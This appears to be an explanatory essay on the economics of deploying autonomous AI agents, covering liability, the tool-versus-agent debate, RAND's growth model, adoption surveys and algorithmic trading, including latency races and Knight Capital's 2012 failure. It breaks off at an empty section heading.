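# Why it pays to deploy digital agents in markets, communications and public debate

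## What a digital agent is and when it pays to use one

A digital agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as trades, messages, phone calls or posts, without a person approving each one. Narrow versions have operated on stock exchanges for decades. More recently, developers have built general-purpose agents by adding memory, planning and access to other software to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents as systems capable of complex, goal-directed action across many domains "with limited external control". In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey, 62% of respondents at 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents (cited in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent products by Staufer, Feng and colleagues,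 2026).

People usually deploy digital agents for gain, whether or not that gain is money. A broker wants better trades, a debt collector wants more repayments, a campaign wants more votes, and each can give the job to software or to a person. They can decide largely by calculating which would gain them more. The the better choice for them may not be better for everyone else, because some of the harm from a bad trade or a false letter falls on people who had no say in the decision.

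### Agents, tools and the people behind them

An AI system told to keep a household's electricity bill low is a digital agent if it watches the tariffs and switches supplier on its own. If it only lists three cheaper tariffs and leaves the householder to pick one and sign, it is a tool, because it informs or advises while a person decides and acts. Both may run on the same language model. The difference is human approval, a person's check of an action before it takes effect, so a single setting ("ask me first") can turn the agent into a tool.

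Staufer and colleagues used stricter criteria for their catalogue. A product had to work with little oversight, carry out at least three steps in a row towards a broad goal, change things in the world as well as converse, and adapt to new tasks. A stock-trading algorithm or an automated debt collector would not qualify, because each does only one job. Both still act without approval, so the economics below also apply to them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, meaning how far a system runs without its user's involvement, from the power to change its surroundings. A payment system that can move any sum but asks for approval every time has little autonomy. A program that sorts old photographs all night is highly autonomous, even though it can change very little.

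Approval matters because it decides how harm travels. A chatbot often does damage only when its user acts on the output, as Staufer and colleagues point out, whereas an agent can do damage directly. With a tool, somebody at least has the chance to notice that the cheap tariff comes with a two-year lock-in. (Whether tools can survive competition from agents is a dispute of its own.)

The householder in this example is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work and collects the gain. A householder who installs the agent is both. If a price-comparison company instead runs the agent for a million homes and earns a commission on every switch, the company is the deployer. Its interests can differ from the householder's, since the tariff with the highest commission may not be the cheapest. The European Union's AI Act defines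 "deployer" more narrowly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the term covers any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use, so it would include the company but not the householder.

The householder is also a natural person, the law's term for a human being. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts and be sued, which includes both the householder and the electricity company. The agent is neither a natural person nor a legal person. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel on law and technology, concluded that an AI system has no legal personality in English law and cannot owe duties or incur liability. Some lawyers and economists have raised the possibility of changing this.

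The word "agent" is therefore slightly misleading. In common law, an agent is a person who consents to act for another person and owes that person loyalty. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, note that this definition does not necessarily cover what businesses call agents. The law limits self-dealing by human agents, but software has no legal duties, so a householder with a complaint about a commission has to find a person or company to hold responsible.

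### The deployer's sum

For a single task, the deployer's choice comes down to this:

Net gain = b − c − (p × k × D)

The deployer's net gain from using an agent is b − c − pkD. Here b is the benefit of the task to the deployer, and c is the running cost, including computing, software fees and any human check. The chance of a costly error is p, the total loss from such an error is D, and k is the share of that loss the deployer bears, from 0 to 1. The same formula applies to a person, with wages in place of computing, and the deployer prefers the agent when the agent's net gain is larger.

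Suppose the agent and the person do equally valuable work, an error costs the same whoever makes it, and the deployer bears the same part of it in both cases. The comparison then shrinks to one condition. The agent wins when

saving in running cost > k × D × (agent's extra chance of error)

So an agent can make more mistakes than a person and still be the better choice for the deployer. How many more depends heavily on k. If the deployer bears none of the loss from mistakes, the cheaper worker is the better choice regardless of its error rate.

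Harm that others bear is missing from the sum. Economists call it an external cost: harm from an action that falls on people other than the one who profits from it. Its expected size per task is p × (1 − k) × D, and private gain exceeds social gain by that amount. (Outsiders can benefit too, in which case the deployer's sum understates the social gain.)

### A letter for five cents

The pressure to use agents comes from the difference in cost, as an example with invented figures shows. A person who earns $30 an hour takes 20 minutes to write a letter, so the letter costs $10. An agent writes it for 5 cents, and someone spends two minutes reading the draft before it goes out, which costs another $1.

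| Way of working (illustrative) | Cost per letter | Letters per person in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes | $10.00 | 24 |
| An agent writes, a person checks | $1.05 | 240 |
| An agent writes, nobody checks | $0.05 | no human limit |

The agent has cut the cost by almost nine-tenths, and the human check now accounts for about 95% of the remaining cost. If computing became 90% cheaper, a checked letter would still cost a little over $1, while dropping the check would cut the cost to 5 cents. A rival that drops it pays one twenty-first as much per letter and can send as many letters as it likes, while a firm that keeps the check can send only 240 per checker per day. Competition therefore pushes deployers to give up human approval, even those who would rather keep it.

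Whether dropping the check is a mistake depends on how often it stops errors and how much damage they would do. Suppose it stops an error in one letter out of 50, and each such error would do $200 of damage. The check then prevents $4 of expected damage per letter for $1. A deployer who bears all the damage will keep it. If the deployer bears only a tenth of the damage, the check saves them just 40 cents a letter, so they will drop it. They then gain 60 cents a letter, while other people lose $3.60. The deployer could instead check one letter in ten, for a total cost of 15 cents a letter. This would probably catch a fault that runs through the whole batch, but it would miss most one-off mistakes.

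Agents also cost less than people in real comparisons. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) set people and agents the same tasks and found that the agents took 88.6% less time. The people charged $24.79 a task on average, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since overtaken both. The study describes the saving as potential, because it depends on the agents' work being good enough. The agents' figures also leave out any human checking the work may still need. With Claude Sonnet 4, that checking could cost up to $22 a task before the person became the cheaper option.

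On very fast tasks, waiting for a human check can mean missing the opportunity. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Virtual Agent Economies* that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible. A trader who stops to approve an order may find that the price is no longer available. In the formula, this reduces b to zero instead of raising c.

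### What decides the deployer's part of the loss

Much therefore depends on k, and the law is the obvious place to look for its value. According to SCL, the UK taskforce concluded that careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but that liability without fault is rare and mostly confined to AI inside a physical product. A deployer who took reasonable care and still sent out a harmful letter may therefore owe nothing. But the taskforce's examples of professional negligence include failing to supervise or verify an AI system's output, so a law firm that skips the check to save a dollar may raise its own k.

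Liability is also worth only what the deployer can pay. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such an injurer takes too little care because it has less at stake than the courts assume. Insurance could restore the incentive if the insurer can see how careful the client is and sets the premium accordingly. But a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure itself against claims it will never pay, which is the argument for making cover compulsory. Large companies are also judgment-proof when the loss is catastrophic. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that the people behind an agent may be abroad, dead or hard to find. Reputation can encourage care where liability doesn't, since a bank that sends false letters can lose customers even if the case never reaches court, but an unknown firm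 has little reputation to lose.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds this pressure into a model of a whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it equals the checker's wage, times the wait before a mistake shows, divided by the checker's experience. Faulty code can fail in milliseconds, while a bad venture investment may take years to come to light, and somebody is liable until then. Each firm in the model maximises revenue minus spending on computing and checks, minus ℓ × X. Here X is the amount of agent labour, times the share of it that nobody can affordably verify, times the degree to which the agents stray from what people intended. The multiplier ℓ, the "priced liability wedge", is the extent to which that risk reaches the firm's accounts, and it plays much the same role as k.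 As ℓ approaches zero, firms cut spending on checks to the feasible minimum and deploy agents unchecked, which is rational for each firm but increases the total harm.

More encouragingly, the model also implies that when ℓ is above zero, a firm that deploys more agents has reason to spend more on checking, because its exposure grows with their number. All of these results are theoretical, and they depend mostly on the assumption that checking stays expensive. AI can speed up checking as well as writing. Catalini and colleagues allow for that, but they warn that an AI checker built like the agent it checks will tend to miss the same errors.

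### Possible advantages and handicaps

An agent differs from a natural person in ways that should change one or another term of the sum. The entries below are hypotheses, not findings, and one that holds on a stock exchange may not hold in telephone calls.

| Trait of the agent | Expected effect for the deployer |
|---|---|
| **Possible advantages** | |
| Speed | Higher benefit where the quickest wins |
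| Parallel copies | Many tasks at the same moment |
| Constant availability | Work at night and at weekends |
| Low marginal cost (the cost of one more letter, call or trade) | Tasks too small to justify a wage become worth doing |
| Memory | Use of every earlier contact or price |
| Uniform conduct | Fewer lapses from the rules |
| No fatigue | The same error rate in the tenth hour as in the first |
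| **Possible handicaps** | |
| No reputation or liability of its own | Others want a person or company to stand behind the deal |
| Errors shared by all copies | One flaw spoils thousands of tasks together |
| Distrust | People hang up, refuse or discount what they read |
| Susceptibility to manipulation | Outsiders can steer the agent against its principal |

Some of the advantages come with conditions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that employers spend money monitoring workers because most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an agent with no tendency to shirk. But they also stress that nobody can be sure what a modern agent is optimising. An employer who no longer has to check an agent's effort may therefore have to check its goals, which are harder to observe. Agents could also lower transaction costs, the costs of using a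 market apart from the price, but an agent that shops tirelessly is of little use if a seller can change what it buys by planting text on a web page. Tomašev and colleagues list vulnerability to such manipulation among the known flaws of existing agents.

People's distrust of AI agents depends on their knowing that they are dealing with one. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. A disclosure rule, which requires deployers to tell people they are dealing with a machine, might therefore put a deployer at a disadvantage even when the agent's work is flawless.

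Copies of one agent behave uniformly, so they also share errors. Hadfield and Koh expect these correlated mistakes not to cancel out in aggregate, and since nearly all the products in the 2025 index rest on three families of language model, rival deployers may share flaws too. A second illustrative calculation shows how this affects the deployer's incentives. If a thousand clerks write one letter each, with a 1% chance of a $200 error, about ten letters go wrong and the damage is around $2,000. If a thousand copies of an agent write the letters instead, with a 1% chance that a common flaw spoils every letter, the average damage is still $2,000, but it comes as a $200,000 loss in about one batch in a hundred. A firm with $50,000 pays for the clerks' mistakes in full. For the agent's mistakes, it pays at most $50,000 once in a hundred batches, or $500 per batch on average, and the recipients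 bear the other $1,500, even if the law holds the firm liable for the full amount.

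## The argument that agents will outcompete tools that only advise

A firm that drops the human check on its letters can undercut a firm that keeps it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by an independent researcher who writes under the name Gwern, uses this kind of pressure to make a general case against relying on tools. The essay responds to a proposal made in the early 2010s by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one but doesn't drive the car. In his view, most software works out which action would score highest and then either displays it or carries it out. If programmers can keep those two steps apart, they can build a very capable AI that only displays the action, and people would get most of the benefit at much less risk.

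Gwern thinks such a system would lose to one that acts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. **Economic:** People want things done. They want advice only as a means to that.
2. **Economic:** A person who has to approve every action slows the system down and, once the system is good enough, causes more errors than they catch.
3. **Economic:** In a competitive market or a war, users who let their systems act will therefore beat users who don't, unless the agents are considerably worse.
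4. **Technical:** A system that chooses its own actions, including what to learn from and how long to compute, also becomes more intelligent than one that can't.
5. **Conclusion:** Agents beat tools at both acting and thinking, so an arrangement in which everybody uses only tools is unstable.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

The point about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision. However fast the program gets, the pair will never trade more than twice as fast as they do now. The two-minute check on each letter limits speed in the same way.

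Catching mistakes can justify a slow human check on an AI, but Gwern argues that this stops being true as the AI improves, and points to "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now mostly prepare the openings. People who only approve an AI's choices also tend to lose the skill they would need to challenge them.

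Chess is an unusually good example for this argument because every game has an undisputed result, so players could see when their own input had begun to hurt their play. A company whose agent negotiates ten-year leases would find out much later, if at all, that its own input was doing harm.

Gwern also cites airliners, where human error now causes most accidents, so it is unclear whether pilots make flights safer. Airlines still put pilots in the cockpit, and Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about failures that affect every copy at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there". The economic half of the argument therefore predicts a trend toward agents without saying when it will happen.

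### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern puts more weight on the technical premise. The argument for it is that an agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. The argument also compares the best possible systems, which may not be the ones anybody can afford to build.

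The rest of the argument is a long list of techniques that work better because the system makes choices. Some choices happen within a single calculation, as when a neural network uses "attention" to select which parts of its input get the most processing. Other choices concern training. Suppose a system has to learn the credit score above which a bank grants loans. With randomly chosen applicants, it needs on the order of 100 examples to get within 1%. If it can pick its own examples, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time, halving the range, and get equally close with about seven.

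There are also choices that affect the outside world. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations, and one of its engineers called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. (The gain was YouTube's. Whether viewers were better off is a separate matter.)

These examples are not enough to support the conclusion. A chatbot uses attention in every sentence it writes, and a system can select its own training data for months, yet both are tools if a person decides what to do with the output. Gwern uses "agent" for any system that makes useful choices, including choices about its own computing. The technical premise is an argument against human approval only where a system has to try things in the real world and learn from what happens. Gwern would reply that the boundary is artificial, since so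 many drivers follow Google Maps that its advice changes the traffic. That is a fair point about popular tools, but it also suggests that a tool can gain much of an agent's advantage while the driver stays in control.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how much output an advanced economy would give up by allowing only tools. It compares two extremes. AI assists people but never replaces them in "Tool World", while in "Agent World" it can do any job at least as well as a person and can multiply. The two economies produce goods as follows:

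Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the output of one agent relative to one worker. H grows slowly, with the population, while N grows with the stock of computing hardware. Society buys this hardware with a share of its output, at prices that fall by 15% a year. After a "takeoff" year, agents can help create more agents, so their number can grow faster than the hardware.

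Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher more productive, while in Agent World, agents do research themselves.

Nobody knows most of the inputs, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input at random from a set range, runs both economies from the same starting point in 2025 to 2045, and repeats this 1,000 times. The main ranges, with Sytsma's own grading of the evidence, were these:

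| Input | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output of a researcher who uses AI tools | 10% to 90% | Weak |
| Share of GDP spent on AI hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Weak |
| Output of one agent relative to one worker (ω) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Ideas from one agent relative to one human researcher | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Full-time agents per unit of computing | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
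| Earliest takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |

On average, Agent World's economy grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World's by 2.0%. An economy without any AI grew by 1.8%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, which the report's summary rounds down to three times.

The multiple of 3.6 is an average of the 1,000 ratios, and a few extreme runs account for much of it. In some runs, Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. The median gap was 2.6 points, which compounds over 20 years to an economy about 65% larger. Even a gap of 3.8 points compounds only to about double. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

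### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as limited by the human population and then lifts that limit in Agent World. In the production equations, the outcome depends strongly on the inputs. With one agent for every human worker, and capital and technology unchanged, output rises by 57% if each agent does the work of one person and is almost five times as large if each does the work of ten. The simulation draws the number of people each agent can match from a range of 1 to 10, although Sytsma accepts that existing systems may be below 1. The number of agents a unit of computing can support best predicted the gap between the two worlds, and its range spans a factor of 1,000.

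The model's assumptions also disfavor tools. In the model, tools raise output only by speeding up research, so one that lets a clerk write twice as many letters adds nothing directly. Yet the range for tools draws on studies in which AI made people 14% to 60% more productive in various ordinary jobs. Counting the clerk's extra letters as output would narrow the gap between tools and agents, but probably not close it, because people would still limit total output.

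Agent World assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that the change brings no unemployment or unrest. In the deployer's sum, the model includes the benefits and running costs of agents but leaves out the errors. Sytsma acknowledges this and calculates that the omitted benefits of tools would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up the difference, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. Sytsma considers that a modest threshold when the danger is human extinction. But bringing the takeoff forward by a year was worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median case, which would be a strong incentive to hurry.

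The model contains no rival firms or countries, so it can't show that agents outcompete anything. That claim rests on Gwern's argument. If both are right, the model gives a rough upper bound on the gains from deploying agents, before subtracting the unknown losses from accidents.

### Where the intelligence sits

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes Gwern's technical premise. Barak accepts that people will build useful agents and doesn't insist on a human in every loop, but argues that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In Barak's view, training a model to predict a fixed body of data, which involves no action, is hard to beat as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. Even a chatbot model such as GPT-3.5 consisted mostly of such a predictor. Barak estimates that training the predictor took 99.9% of the computing, and a light adapter then made it useful.

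GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. But the objection still seriously weakens the claim that intelligence requires agency. It barely affects the economic premises and may even support them. If a small addition turns a passive model into an agent, any deployer who owns the model can make it cheaply, and a policy of building only tools becomes harder to enforce.

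### Slow organisations

Another objection is that even if agents are capable, people may be slow to make use of them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the technology. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the hospital and the regulator are the slow steps, and a company can't remove them by changing a setting. Two of the three made the same case earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

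Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has advanced rapidly, and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. RAND's Agent World, by contrast, assumes that every AI researcher is at least as good as a human one, and much of its growth comes from these AI researchers.

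A defender of Gwern can reply that bottlenecks delay the gains without removing the incentive. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to reform institutions so the benefits arrive sooner. The objection is also much stronger for a drug, which has to pass through dozens of organisations, than for a share order or an automated phone call, which passes through hardly any.

### A model in which powerful AI benefits nobody else

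Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* whether the gains would reach anyone besides the powerful AIs. The participants in their model can be people or AIs. They make products for themselves and each other, and a fixed stock of money circulates among them forever.

With two participants, A spends a share p of its money on B's products and the rest on its own, while B spends a share q of its money on A's. In the long run, A holds q/(p + q) of all the money. If a dollar brings A a benefit of a when spent on its own products and b when spent on B's, A's long-run benefit per round is

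q × [pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q)

Buying more from B gets A better products but leaves it with less money. Calculus shows that A gains from raising p only if q × (b − a) is greater than a. Since q can't exceed 1, B's products have to be at least twice as good per dollar as A's own. For example, if B spends everything on A, then A ends up with all the money by buying nothing from B and half of it by buying everything from B, so each dollar has to buy twice the benefit to make up for the loss. The same condition applies to B. Unless both conditions hold, there is no trade in equilibrium, a state in which neither gains by changing its own spending.

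The paper takes its title from a version with two powerful AIs and two less capable humans. Every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human, so the AIs have no reason to buy from the humans. Money that a human spends on the AIs never comes back, and a human who keeps buying from them ends up with nothing. In equilibrium the two groups don't trade, and the AIs are of no use to the humans.

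This depends on strong assumptions. The stock of money never grows, participants never change their spending shares, and only the outcome in the infinitely long run counts, so decades of benefit before then have no weight. The benefit per dollar is also fixed, so a human who has lost every customer can't win them back by cutting prices. Most importantly for digital agents, each AI in the four-way case spends its money for itself. An agent that trades for a principal hands over the profit, and the principal spends some of it on rent and haircuts. Cai and colleagues mostly leave such arrangements to future work.

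The result is still a reason for caution about the RAND figures. Sytsma counts everything the agents produce as a gain for people, but acknowledges that this assumption could fail if the returns went mainly to the AI systems. A similar problem could arise if the returns went to human owners who spend little outside their own circle.

### Adoption up to late 2026

If agents are profitable, businesses should be adopting them. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any of their functions in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six rounds of the survey and found that 40.7% of businesses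 with at least 250 employees had used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

Other measures of AI adoption are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The surveys differ in the firms they cover and the questions they use, so the gaps between their results are weak evidence of trends.

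These figures are for AI in general. The Census question gives "virtual agents" as one example alongside machine learning and voice recognition, so an accountant who asked a chatbot about a spreadsheet formula counts the same as a company whose agents answer every customer call. The wording used since 19 October 2026 calls AI "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, but it still groups agents with data analysis. McKinsey's 62% figure from mid-2025 is about agents, but "at least experimenting" covers small trials as well as full deployment. How many businesses let AI act without approval is therefore largely unknown.

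AI's measured effects are small so far. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Respondents expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three, or a little under 0.3% a year. That annual gain is close to what AI adds in RAND's Tool World and about a tenth of what it adds in the median run of Agent World.

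The comparison doesn't settle much, because in most runs Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead, and the executives answered when most firms had little experience of agents. National averages are also a weak test of Gwern's argument. It implies that agents will spread first in tasks where waiting for a person does a lot of harm and mistakes do little, and these surveys don't separate those tasks from others.

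## Fast trading machines on stock exchanges

A trader on a stock exchange can lose a trade by being a few millionths of a second late. Firms there have let software act without human approval for decades, which makes exchanges the best-documented case of digital agents. Most of this software does algorithmic trading, in which a program determines when to buy or sell, at what price and how much, usually by rules that people wrote in advance. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind. Its programs can do far less than an agent built on a language model, but no person could act quickly enough to do their job.

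### How a latency race works

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell it. The gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is the spread. Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that quote both prices all day and hope to earn the spread. In the Bank of England speech *Frenemies at the gates*, Jackson (2026) describes the growing importance of specialist electronic market makers, which bring banks business and compete with them.

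A quote stands until somebody accepts it or the market maker withdraws it. If news changes the value of the share, a fast trader can accept the quote at the old price. Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message reaches the exchange. An example with invented figures goes like this:

1. A market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01.
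2. A jump in the price of stock-index futures implies that the share is now worth £10.04.
3. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the old quote. At the same moment, the computers of two rival firms send orders to buy at £10.01.
4. The first rival's order arrives 30 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the news, the second rival's after 37 and the cancellation after 39.
5. The exchange handles messages in order of arrival. The first rival gets all 1,000 shares for £10.01 each and makes £30 if it can sell them at £10.04. The other two messages fail, and the market maker is £30 worse off.

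A person takes about 200,000 microseconds just to react to a signal, so no human trader can beat these machines on speed. People can still compete when the news takes some thought to interpret, such as when they must judge whether a regulator will block a merger.

### What the races are worth

Ordinary market data record trades and standing quotes but not failed attempts, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used the messages that firms exchange with the London Stock Exchange, which include the failures. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* reports a sample of 2.2 billion messages, covering every share in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The researchers counted a race, roughly, when several firms went for the same quote almost simultaneously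 and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about 20% of all trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But there are so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimate they are worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure. The estimate excludes futures, bonds and currencies.

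Market makers bear the initial losses from the races, but they pass on much of the cost by quoting worse prices to everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the effect at roughly 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. An investor who trades twice a year would not notice this, but a pension fund that trades billions pays a significant sum. They also calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity, meaning the cost of being able to trade immediately, by 17%.

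### Why firms keep paying for speed

Suppose two equally fast firms share £10 million a year from winning races. A faster data link costs £3 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race. The first firm's annual profit is then:

| | Rival keeps the old link | Rival buys the faster link |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the old link** | £5 million | £0 |
| **Firm buys the faster link** | £7 million | £2 million |

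Each firm does better by buying the link, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy it and end up with £2 million each instead of £5 million. They are again equally fast, so they face the same choice at the next improvement in speed.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) describes how Spread Networks spent a reported $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon even faster. Prices in New York reacted to Chicago a little sooner, but it is hard to think of an investment decision that a few milliseconds would improve.

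Defenders of fast trading reply that automation has made trading cheaper for everybody. The best evidence comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began updating its quotes automatically, in some shares earlier than in others. This helped algorithms, which need fresh prices. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used the staggered timing to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes, and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, particularly for large companies.

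That is good evidence for replacing human quoting with software, but much weaker evidence for having machines race each other, because spreads could be narrow without the winner being five microseconds ahead. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then auction them all at a single price. Computers would still do the trading and people would still be too slow, but firms would have to compete on price. Most large stock exchanges still process orders one at a time.

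### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) detailed what went wrong in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg back on. The function should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that tracked those shares, so Power Peg kept sending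 orders.

From 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had several chances to catch the fault:

- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router.
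- While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

A group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million within days, and a rival merged with it in 2013. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

Knight bore nearly all of the loss itself, so *k*, the deployer's share of the damage, was close to 1. A high *k* gives a firm a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help the firm find dead code on a server. Nobody could have approved 4 million trades individually. Knight lacked a quick way to stop everything, and it lost about $10 million a minute on average.

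### Rules for algorithmic traders

The SEC adopted the main US rule on direct access to exchanges in 2010, before the failure, and Knight was the first firm it punished for breaking the rule. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, adds its own requirements and guidance. In the European Union, the MiFID II directive and its technical standards have applied since 2018, and Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU.

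| Control | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Firms must test an algorithm before using it and after any substantial change | FINRA guidance recommends testing as part of a broker's duty to supervise |
| Limits | Automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages | Brokers must block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous in price or size |
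| Kill switch | Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately | FINRA guidance recommends a way to shut an algorithm down quickly |
| Responsibility | The trading firm, even if it bought the software from somebody else | The broker with access to the exchange, whose chief executive certifies the controls every year |

None of these controls requires a person to approve each trade. Software may trade on its own, but people must test the program, set its limits, watch the alerts and be able to shut it down. Liability is also clear, because a licensed firm is behind every order. Most deployers of digital agents face considerably fewer requirements.

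But the controls apply to each firm separately. Each has to show that its own program behaves properly, and a market can fail even when every program in it does what its owner intended.

### Herding

Herding means that many traders, or trading systems, make the same move at the same time. Suppose ten funds own the same share, and each has a program that sells its holding once the price has fallen by a certain amount. Each sale pushes the price down by another percentage point. If the triggers are spread out at falls of 5%, 8%, 11% and so on, bad news that knocks 5% off the price sets off one sale, and the fall stops at 6%. If all ten triggers are set at 5%, every program sells and the fall reaches 15%, even though each program is just as sensible as in the first case.

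In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by several per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official investigation found that a large automated sale of index futures had met a shortage of buyers. For a while, high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts among themselves, so the heavy trading reflected very little real demand. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

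Newer AI could make the problem worse if firms that used to write their own programs start to rent the same models. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern in November about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. The three model families behind most commercial agents are one such group. Firms give their agents different instructions, data and limits, but nobody yet knows how much variety this produces under stress.

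### Coordination without an agreement

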